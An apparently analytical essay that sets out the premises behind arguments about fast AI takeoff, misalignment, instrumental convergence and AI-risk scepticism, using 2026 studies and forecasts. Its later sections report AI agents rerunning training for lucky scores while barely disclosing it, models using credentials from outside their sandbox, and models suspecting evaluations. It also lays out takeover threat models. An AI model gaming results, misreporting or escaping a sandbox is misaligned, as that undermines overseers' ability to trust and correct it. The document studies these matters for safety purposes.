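*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the main questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional money for chips, and they did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The overall scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

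The agents' main weakness was judgement. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. When AI reviewers pointed out serious problems, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They also left more than half of the model budget unspent, although their papers had not met their own standard. The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

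These results count against line 2 for the models tested, but they may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Companies also have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. The important question for forecasting takeoff is how soon agents will develop the judgement they lacked, and two papers and one training technique provide little evidence about that.

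### Progress at twice the speed

A laboratory's progress can speed up long before AI can do all its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. METR based its published figure on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

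The result depends heavily on the choice of tests and models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies gives 1.4. Most of the tests also have clear answers, and the agents in the two studies above had trouble with work that doesn't. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a guess. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

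On its own, this acceleration isn't evidence that r is above 1. In the model, growth speeds up whenever research effort rises quickly enough, whatever r is. If AI assistance multiplied research effort by six and λ were 0.4, progress would double in speed even with r at only 0.8. The boost would later fade unless research effort kept rising quickly. To learn about r, one would need to see whether progress kept accelerating after AI had taken over most of the research, when no large one-off gain from automation remained.

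METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That bears directly on line 4, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. So outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often has several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up much more than Anthropic's overall progress has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. The calculation has four steps:

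1. Progress comes from both computing power and software. If each had contributed half of past growth, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double while computing power grew as before. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Software improvements need both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9.
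3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so more labour is needed to keep up the pace. This raises the estimate to perhaps 10.
4. If this speed-up grows as AI improves, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Step 2 implicitly assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. If the two were strict complements, like left and right shoes, no amount of extra labour could double progress by itself. The required speed-up also depends on the weight given to labour. If labour contributed only a third, the speed-up would have to be between 2 cubed and 3 cubed, or 8 to 27 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain but says it is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say they get about 12 times as much done. Agreement with staff reports is weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026)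 said that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

### The forecast for 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. Roughly, this is AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

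They start from the claim that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That figure fits METR's doubling if AI caused 80% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, because 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The estimate therefore assumes that METR's guess about AI's share is about right, and that scores on well-defined tests track the kind of progress that leads to automated research. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the factor would be 1.4. If the estimate that includes other companies' models is right and AI caused 80% of that acceleration, the factor would be 1.3.

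Lifland and colleagues then made several forecasts, which depend on different premises.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", skill at choosing what to try | By the end of 2027 | The current pace continues without further acceleration |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 | Staff judge this accurately, and the trend is exponential |
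| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 | The remaining tasks are no harder to automate than earlier ones |
| Use Davidson's simple takeoff model | During 2027 | A software intelligence explosion happens |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 | The model is right about what such a speed-up implies |

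The first three methods give similar dates without assuming that the feedback accelerates progress, so the forecast of automated research depends less on line 3 than it might seem. Davidson's model can't support lines 3 and 4 because it assumes an explosion.

The full model's result is the most open to doubt. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the simulations that match the speed-up is a bit like taking a weather model that gave a 4% chance of snow today and predicting tomorrow's weather from the few simulations in which it snowed. This works if the model represents snow well and today was unusual, but the unexpected snow is also a reason to suspect the model. Lifland and colleagues look for mistakes in the full model, without reaching strong conclusions. They also found that the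 model's forecast moved later when they required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025, described a takeoff over the course of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a summer update raised this to about 75%. By November, however, the research speed-up attributed to AI appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, since AI can contribute more than expected to research while the abilities produced so far are behind schedule. Anyone who says that progress is ahead of or behind *AI 2027* should therefore specify whether they mean AI's contribution to research or its abilities.

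All the 2027 dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown (line 5). A long industry-wide pause would make the dates irrelevant even if the rest of the forecast were correct.

### The argument for a slow takeoff

The most common argument for a slow takeoff is also short: "AI research needs experiments and training runs, so takeoff will be slow." Its full version could be:

1. AI research needs experiments and training runs, which take time and computing power. (Stated.)
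2. During takeoff, the supply of computing power will grow no faster than it does now. (Implicit.)
3. Better ideas and software will do little to reduce the experiments that progress requires. (Implicit.)
4. These limits will hold progress close to its present pace. (Implicit.)
5. At close to its present pace, AI will need many years to go from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. (Implicit.)
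6. Therefore takeoff will be slow. (Stated.)

A bottleneck only sets a maximum speed, which could be far above the current one. Line 4 is easy to overlook because people often move straight from "there is a bottleneck" to "there will be no great speed-up". A discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa gives the example of researchers who spend half their time coding. If nothing can replace the other half of their time, perfect coding AI at most doubles their output. The same reasoning allows a tenfold increase if AI can take over 90% of the work, and a twentyfold increase if it can take over 95%. Anyone who argues from bottlenecks therefore has to say how much of the work the bottlenecks affect.

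METR's estimate counts against line 4. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, the limits did not hold it to the old pace, though they may still hold it to three or four times that pace. Mowshowitz notes that one forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so informed people had misjudged the limit, or at least the date of reaching it. But the evidence comes from one company, which may be running more experiments for reasons that won't last.

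Line 5 can also fail without any further acceleration. At a constant rate of one doubling every three months, a thousandfold improvement in software takes two and a half years. Whether that counts as slow depends on what people need to do in that time. That period may be long enough to replace a badly designed AI system, but too short to negotiate and enforce a treaty.

Defenders of slow takeoff can also argue that r is below 1. This argument needs none of the premises above, but it assumes a modest starting speed, since a large initial jump can bring many doublings before progress slows. Others argue that institutions will take years to adopt what AI can do, but this argument concerns AI's effects on society more than its abilities in the laboratory.

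The fast argument assumes that small experiments are good enough and the slow argument assumes they are not, which makes this a promising crux. A developer could test it by recording which techniques looked good in small experiments and how many of them still worked in its largest models. If most did, and continued to do so as the gap in size grew, people on the slow side would have a reason to move towards the fast side. If most failed, people on the fast side would have a reason to expect computing power to limit research even after AI can do all the thinking.

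### From fast takeoff to catastrophe

A fast takeoff is not itself a catastrophe. To get from one to the other, an argument needs several more premises:

1. The new systems will have aims that conflict with people's.
2. Developers will not make the systems safe in the time available.
3. The systems will be able to turn their intelligence into power outside the laboratory.
4. No person, government or rival AI will be able to stop them.
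5. People will never recover control.

A faster takeoff makes some of these more likely. It leaves less time for safety work, but the same AI researchers could also speed up that work. Premise 2 therefore needs a reason to expect safety research to fall behind. One possible reason is that AI agents have so far done best on problems with an automatic score, which much safety research lacks. Kirgis and colleagues found this kind of weakness, though in ordinary AI research.

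Speed also affects premise 4, because it makes a short lead more valuable. A developer six months ahead of its rivals is two doublings ahead if software doubles every three months, but thirteen if it doubles every two weeks. With the larger lead, its system might have no equal to keep it in check. The calculation assumes that rivals don't steal or copy the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. Theft would shrink the lead, but it would also give more groups access to the system.

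Premise 3 needs a separate argument, since a system can be very good at improving software and still depend on people for electricity, chips and physical work. The growth model does not include factories or armies, so we cannot infer from a very high value of S how quickly AI could acquire them. Someone might accept the whole fast-takeoff argument and still expect a period in which superintelligent systems exist but people can cut off their electricity.

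People who find a slow takeoff reassuring rely on the further premise that society would use the extra time well. But a slow takeoff also leaves plenty of time for the gradual kind of failure on Cottier and Shah's diagram, in which people see the problems and carry on.

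## Implicit premises in arguments about misalignment

Whether takeoff is fast or slow, AI systems are unlikely to take control from people unless they have aims that conflict with people's. The usual reasons for expecting such aims come from two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A short version of the argument is:

> A superintelligent AI system could have almost any goal. Almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Therefore superintelligent AI will cause a catastrophe.

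Neither premise covers what goals AI systems will actually have or whether anyone could stop them. Philosophers and AI researchers who have examined the argument closely disagree about which of its gaps matters most.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the first claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

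The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, concerns goals that an agent pursues as means to something else. Bostrom argues that some of these would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These goals include survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A system that wants to calculate the digits of pi will calculate more of them if it stays switched on, nobody changes its goal and it has more computers. Even a system with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, might make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count.

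### From the two theses to a catastrophe

Both theses could be true even if nothing goes wrong. If almost any goal is possible, so are goals that suit people, and developers might manage to give every superintelligent system one of those. Bostrom notes that orthogonality is about what is logically possible, not about how easy it would be to give a system a particular goal. In the 2012 paper, he therefore concludes only that we cannot assume a superintelligence would share human values or leave people alone. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he went further and outlined a case for fearing that catastrophe is the "default outcome". But Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom never formulated that argument carefully.

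A fuller version might be:

1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. (Stated.)
2. For a wide range of final goals, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would make success more likely. (Stated.)
3. Developers will build superintelligent systems that consistently pursue goals in the world. (Implicit.)
4. Some of those systems will have goals that they could best achieve by permanently taking control from people, and nothing else they care about will hold them back. (Implicit.)
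5. Those systems will be able to overcome any opposition. (Implicit.)
6. People will not find and correct the problem in time. (Implicit.)
7. Therefore superintelligent AI will cause a catastrophe. (Stated.)

The conclusion follows from lines 3 to 6, given that a permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe. The more famous lines 1 and 2 are not needed for that step and are, in Ennis's terms, backups, or reasons for believing line 4. Orthogonality counters the view that a sufficiently intelligent system would be kind. Instrumental convergence explains how a system with no hostility towards people could still have a reason to disempower them. Someone could accept both theses and still give line 4 a low probability.

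### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces the argument for existential risk from AI to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because it would outdo them at practically everything, which requires general intelligence. But the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one already has. If the two premises use "intelligence" in these different senses, the argument is invalid.

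Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons, so a system that outdid people at everything should be able to do the same. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the loss of control looks doubtful. The program AlphaZero plays Go far better than any person but threatens nobody, because it considers only the board. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it could also win by bribing or killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think so far beyond the game would never consider whether winning matters.

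Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could ask whether to change its goal, but would need a standard for answering. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would judge a new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, so it would nearly always keep the old one. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it for refusing and promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it agreed. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong form of orthogonality, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak form, on which this need only be possible in some suitable environment. The paperclip bargain is a counterexample only to the strong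 form. Even then, the system changes its goal to secure paperclips, not because it has discovered a better goal.

Readers raised similar points in comments on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, where one of the authors posted the paper. One observed that a system can consider any proposition about ethics without being moved by it. Another said that most people who worry about AI think it *could* escape human control, not that it definitely would. The author agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim and that it would then take a different form.

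The replies seem to answer the charge of invalidity, because "intelligence" can mean skill at achieving goals in every domain in both premises. But the replies rely on the further premise that learning moral truths would not make a system act on them. Häggström identifies three claims that would together make this premise false: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Even if all three are true, people might not be safe. For example, if the true morality requires only maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace people with something that feels more of it.

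*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values are not separate. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This doesn't refute the claim that intelligence and values could be separate in principle, but line 4 needs more than that possibility. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest thesis and then rely on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. If values do develop together with intelligence, the important question is which values AI systems will develop. The evolutionary objection is not very reassuring, because an organism's values tend to serve that organism.

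### Would AI systems pursue power?

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that if something would help many agents, many agents will probably pursue it. Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and might fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to acquire resources first.

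To see what remains of the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and calculates which choices it would probably make. The agent is biased towards a choice if it is more likely to make it than it would be by picking at random, which with four options means a probability above 25%. Gallow finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving current desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. There is no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Gallow concludes that these results support Bostrom's fears only weakly, if at all.

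Some readers objected that the method overlooks a bias towards acquiring resources. Suppose an agent has ten complete plans to choose from, and nine of them begin with acquiring a resource. With random desires, each plan is equally likely to be the best, so comparing any two of them shows no bias. But there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins with acquiring the resource. Gallow accepted that an early choice is favoured when it leaves more plans available, but replied that such choices may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Which bias is stronger depends on the decision. Gallow also challenged critics who object to random desires to say which probabilities they would use instead.

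*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a related theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In the theorem, "most" goals favour avoiding shutdown in the sense that avoiding it is best under most ways of assigning values to outcomes. In a simplified example, an agent can be shut down for good or stay in one of two rooms, and it values the three outcomes at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six orders, and a room is best in the other four. With 99 rooms, shutdown is best in only 1% of the orders.

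Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts the outcomes. Suppose developers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If there are 900 of these states and 100 rooms, the same counting implies that 90% of agents would prefer Dreamland. One could conclude that developers have found an easy way to make AI safe, or that a sensible agent would see all 900 states as much the same. If the second is right, counting states doesn't show what agents will do about shutdown either. One can also learn little from the count about a particular agent, which acts on the values it has and not on rearrangements of them. Using the theorem as a forecast requires a premise about which values training is likely to produce.

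Thorstad adds that pursuing power is not the same as pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad could use money for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank, even if it were possible to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI system might likewise want resources and still care enough about people not to take theirs. The last clause of line 4 rules this out, but instrumental convergence doesn't support that clause.

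*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. In Tarsney's model, power is useful for most final goals, but it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing those goals. For example, a large sum of money might give one agent more power than a laboratory would, but give another agent less. The thesis is more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since it could then achieve almost anything.

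Two other papers question details that most versions of the argument leave implicit. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Staying switched on may improve a system's chance of success compared with abandoning the work, but not compared with handing it to a better successor. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rational agents must preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue any of its goals. Gallow's model does predict a bias towards preserving desires, so the papers disagree about this item on Bostrom's list.

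### Coherence theorems and what agents value

A mathematical argument seems to support line 3, the premise that superintelligent systems will pursue goals in the world. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back to its original fruit, with less money. Agents with consistent preferences avoid such losses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a numerical score called utility. People therefore argue that a superintelligence, which would not let anyone exploit it, will maximise utility and so will seek resources and avoid shutdown.

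Rohin Shah, who helped draw the 2019 map of AI safety disputes, objected in an online exchange that the last step is not valid. The theorem doesn't limit what an agent can value. A robot that only twitches is maximising its utility if it values twitching, and it doesn't need resources. Another agent could value obeying every request to shut down without being inconsistent. Shah said the argument needs the premise that the agent's preferences are about states of the world, such as the number of paperclips, to reach its conclusion.

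Shah accepted that the dispute was partly about the word "assumption". Someone who starts by describing an agent with consistent preferences about states of the world may need no further premise. But Shah wanted an argument that there is a real chance that people will build an AI system that causes a catastrophe, and that argument has to show, rather than assume, that developers will build an agent with such preferences.

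Grace (*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, 2022) doubts that an inconsistent system would reliably become consistent. A system that noticed an inconsistency in how it valued fruit might correct one preference and end up with another circle of preferences. Bostrom also notes that an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit it has little reason to remove every inconsistency. The theorem therefore offers only modest support for line 3, and the systems that developers build would provide better evidence.

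### Grace's list of gaps

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, goes through the whole argument and lists its gaps, in most cases describing what the world might be like if the gap mattered. These descriptions work like the stories in a premortem, because each one is a way the conclusion could turn out false.

Several of the gaps concern line 3. A system can be useful without searching for every way to achieve an aim. It could tidy a house by following a huge set of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", with no tendency to find strange new methods. Companies might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who help the company succeed in unexpected ways. Grace imagines AI systems that plan and forecast to make Walmart profitable but never consider manipulating everyone's brains, because they don't behave that way.

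Since 2022, developers have built many AI agents that work towards an objective with little help. But the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed little of the relentlessness described in the argument for catastrophe. They gave up their most ambitious aims early and finished with money left over. This is weak evidence about future systems, since these agents may have lacked the judgement to use the money well.

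Grace also questions whether a system's goals would give it a reason to take control, as line 4 requires. Someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess should not spend the time acquiring resources. Taking over the world might help Grace find romance, but it would take far too much effort to be worthwhile. A takeover might be much easier for an AI system, but anyone making the argument needs to show that it would be easy enough to be the best option. Lines 4 and 5 are connected because the easier a takeover would be, the more goals it would serve. This fits Tarsney's conclusion about agents that could gain nearly absolute power. Someone who estimates the probabilities of the two lines separately and multiplies them could underestimate the risk.

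On line 5, Grace argues that human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and cooperation, not individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from overseas. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. We should not expect a system somewhat more intelligent than one person to outdo a whole society. It might also lack money, legal rights and people's trust, and its human opponents would have their own AI tools.

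This is a good objection to the idea that a single, slightly superhuman system would quickly take over, but a weaker one against many cooperating systems. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Together, they probably couldn't take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. Line 5 therefore depends on how many systems there are and how many of them are working against people.

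Grace also tests the argument by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual can, seek power, and have aims that differ from most people's. The argument therefore seems to imply that corporations will destroy humanity, but few people expect that. A defender could reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations are not intelligent or consistent enough to be so dangerous. Either reply relies on a premise that the original argument should have included. Grace concludes that enough of the argument's gaps might be filled to make AI a reasonable concern, but sees no case that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

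### The argument from training

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, supports line 4 with an argument about how developers make AI systems. Developers don't write a system's goals into it. They adjust an enormous number of numerical weights until the system's behaviour scores well. The book compares this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes. The result was people who like sweet food and sex, and who have since invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Set out in full, the argument is roughly:

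1. Training selects systems for their behaviour and does not directly choose their goals. (Stated.)
2. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training. (Stated.)
3. Developers will not be able to tell which of those goals a system has, or make sure that it has the intended one. (Partly stated.)
4. Once a system is powerful enough to have new options, the difference between its goals and the intended ones will become very large. (Stated.)
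5. Almost none of the unintended goals would be best served by keeping people alive and in control. (Stated.)
6. The system will value human survival too little for that to restrain it. (Often implicit.)
7. Therefore a superintelligent system made this way will have goals that lead it to destroy humanity.

This argument improves on the argument from orthogonality because it gives a reason to expect bad goals, rather than only showing that they are possible. It also does not rely on Gallow's random desires, although line 5 still relies on a judgement about what unintended goals tend to be like.

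One reply is that natural selection is a poor model of a developer. Selection couldn't foresee contraception or test how people would react to it, whereas developers can put a system in unfamiliar situations, look for unwanted behaviour and retrain the system. People who give this reply are in effect rejecting line 3 and assuming that the tests show how the system will behave elsewhere. Critics of the book can accept that training is imperfect and still expect it to work, as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog does.

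Thorstad's objections to earlier arguments of this kind count against line 6. A system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To be catastrophic, a system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding the disempowerment of people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that concern. Known training errors don't show that future errors will be that large, and many of the known examples come from very simple systems. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons.

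That answer shows that GPT-4o understands what people want, but the argument from training is about what a system will do. As Häggström's paperclip example shows, a system can know that something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Still, developers now train systems to act as well as talk, and a system that understands people well is easier to instruct. Thorstad's example is therefore evidence against the old worry that AI would take instructions too literally, but weaker evidence about whether it would follow different aims.

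Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace responds with the example of drawing a face. A child working from memory might forget the nose, but an AI system trained on many photographs almost always includes one. If a system learns human values from examples in the same way, its errors might be no bigger than the differences between people. Grace recognises an exception, which is that a system might understand its situation and pretend to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Its actual values could then be almost anything. The disagreement therefore depends on whether training produces such systems and whether developers would notice.

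### What tests of AI systems have found

In 2023, the evidence for these premises was uneven. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, by Rose Hadshar, found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective but not the intended one. An agent rewarded for hitting targets in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. In a more serious case, an American healthcare system used patients' predicted costs to measure how ill they were. Because less money is spent on care for Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. These cases support line 4 by showing that systems can learn the wrong objective, but neither was catastrophic.

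One study in the review found that when developers had specified a goal badly, more capable agents departed further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly. If that pattern continues, success with today's systems may be weak evidence about later ones. That supports line 4. It also supports line 6, because a sudden change leaves less time for correction.

Evidence of goal misgeneralisation was weaker. Hadshar found examples only in demonstrations, not in systems in ordinary use. Researchers couldn't tell whether a system had learned a different goal or just a habit that failed in a new setting. Developers are also unlikely to deploy a system whose abilities fail along with its goal.

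Hadshar thought the theoretical case for expecting power-seeking was strong but found no convincing example outside simple test environments. Language models had given answers that expressed a wish for power, but they may have been imitating text from their training. The lack of examples was some evidence against line 2 as a prediction about current systems. It was weaker evidence about later systems, which might be more capable or pursue goals more consistently. Hadshar called the overall evidence concerning but inconclusive. The review's six interviewees all worked on existential risk and none was a sceptic, so their views may have been more pessimistic than those of AI researchers in general.

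Newer results involve much more capable systems. Owen and Bye found agents that repeated training runs to get a lucky score and barely reported doing so. The agents had instructions in plain language and could presumably have explained why the practice was misleading. This is evidence for line 4's claim that bad objectives can persist despite good understanding, though the harm was trivial. The incomplete reports are also relevant to line 6, since people are slower to correct a fault they don't hear about.

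Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 are closer to a test of line 2. The company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Using outside credentials to finish a task is a small case of acquiring resources as a means to an end, so the Mythos 5 result shows that capable models sometimes do this. It doesn't show that they want power in general or would take it at people's expense.

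The fall from 39% to 3.1% counts against line 6, because it suggests that developers can greatly reduce a fault once they have found it. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaved well whenever it considered this possibility, and badly otherwise, would behave badly in only about four of 100 such cases, so its test results would look almost as good as those of a model that always behaves well. The finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model, since a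 careful model might consider the possibility because the scenarios look artificial, and then ignore it. But the finding does make good test results weaker evidence against line 6, and it weakens the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that developers can test for bad goals.

None of these results directly tests line 5, because a model can break the rules of a sandbox and still be unable to defeat people who are trying to stop it. They also can't settle line 1, which is about all possible minds.

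The table gives the current assessment of each premise. Observations can change most of these assessments, but only a philosophical argument is likely to settle the first premise.

| Premise | Evidence | Main objection | What would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. | Mainly conceptual: skill at planning can serve any aim. | A system that understood ethics well enough might revise its goals. | A good argument that knowing moral truths compels any intelligent agent to act on them. |
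| 2. Most goals make resources and survival useful. | Theorems about randomly chosen goals. Mythos 5 often used resources from outside its sandbox. | Something can be useful without being worth the cost of pursuing it. | Agents in ordinary use often acquiring money or access that their tasks don't need, or almost never doing so as they become more capable. |
| 3. Superintelligent systems will consistently pursue goals in the world. | AI agents already work on projects for days. | Systems that follow rules or habits might be as useful and easier to trust. | Agents keeping an aim of their own across unrelated tasks, or companies choosing less independent systems. |
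| 4. Some will have goals best served by taking control, with nothing to hold them back. | Specification gaming is common, even in capable systems. | Known errors are small, and systems learn human values from a great deal of data. | A reliable way to read a system's goals from its internal workings. |
| 5. They will be able to overcome any opposition. | Mostly analogies and reasoning about future abilities. | Power also depends on allies, rights, money and tools, which people would have. | Realistic exercises in which AI systems face people equipped with good AI tools. |
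| 6. People will not correct the problem in time. | Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox far less than Mythos 5, but often considered that it might be in a test. | Developers can find faults and train them away. | Equally good results in tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary use, or a serious fault that appears only after release. |

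## Implicit premises in arguments that the risk is small

Refuting the arguments for fast takeoff and misalignment would not show that the risk of AI catastrophe is small. That conclusion needs its own argument, which can leave out premises just as easily. Academics have examined the arguments for high risk more closely. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), for example, reviews the tacit assumptions behind arguments for existential risk. Sceptics mostly make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, where they aren't expected to list their premises.

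In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues take three arguments from the press and rewrite them as premises and conclusions. They aim for a plausible version of each argument and don't attribute it to anyone in particular, so a sceptic may fairly deny holding some of the premises. They define existential risk as the risk of human extinction, which excludes futures in which people survive but hold no power.

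### The Distraction Argument

The usual argument is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now, such as spreading misinformation and eroding privacy. People who make this argument often also question the motives of those who warn about extinction. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology "prophets" for promoting a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep people safe from it.

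The reconstructed argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws about future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

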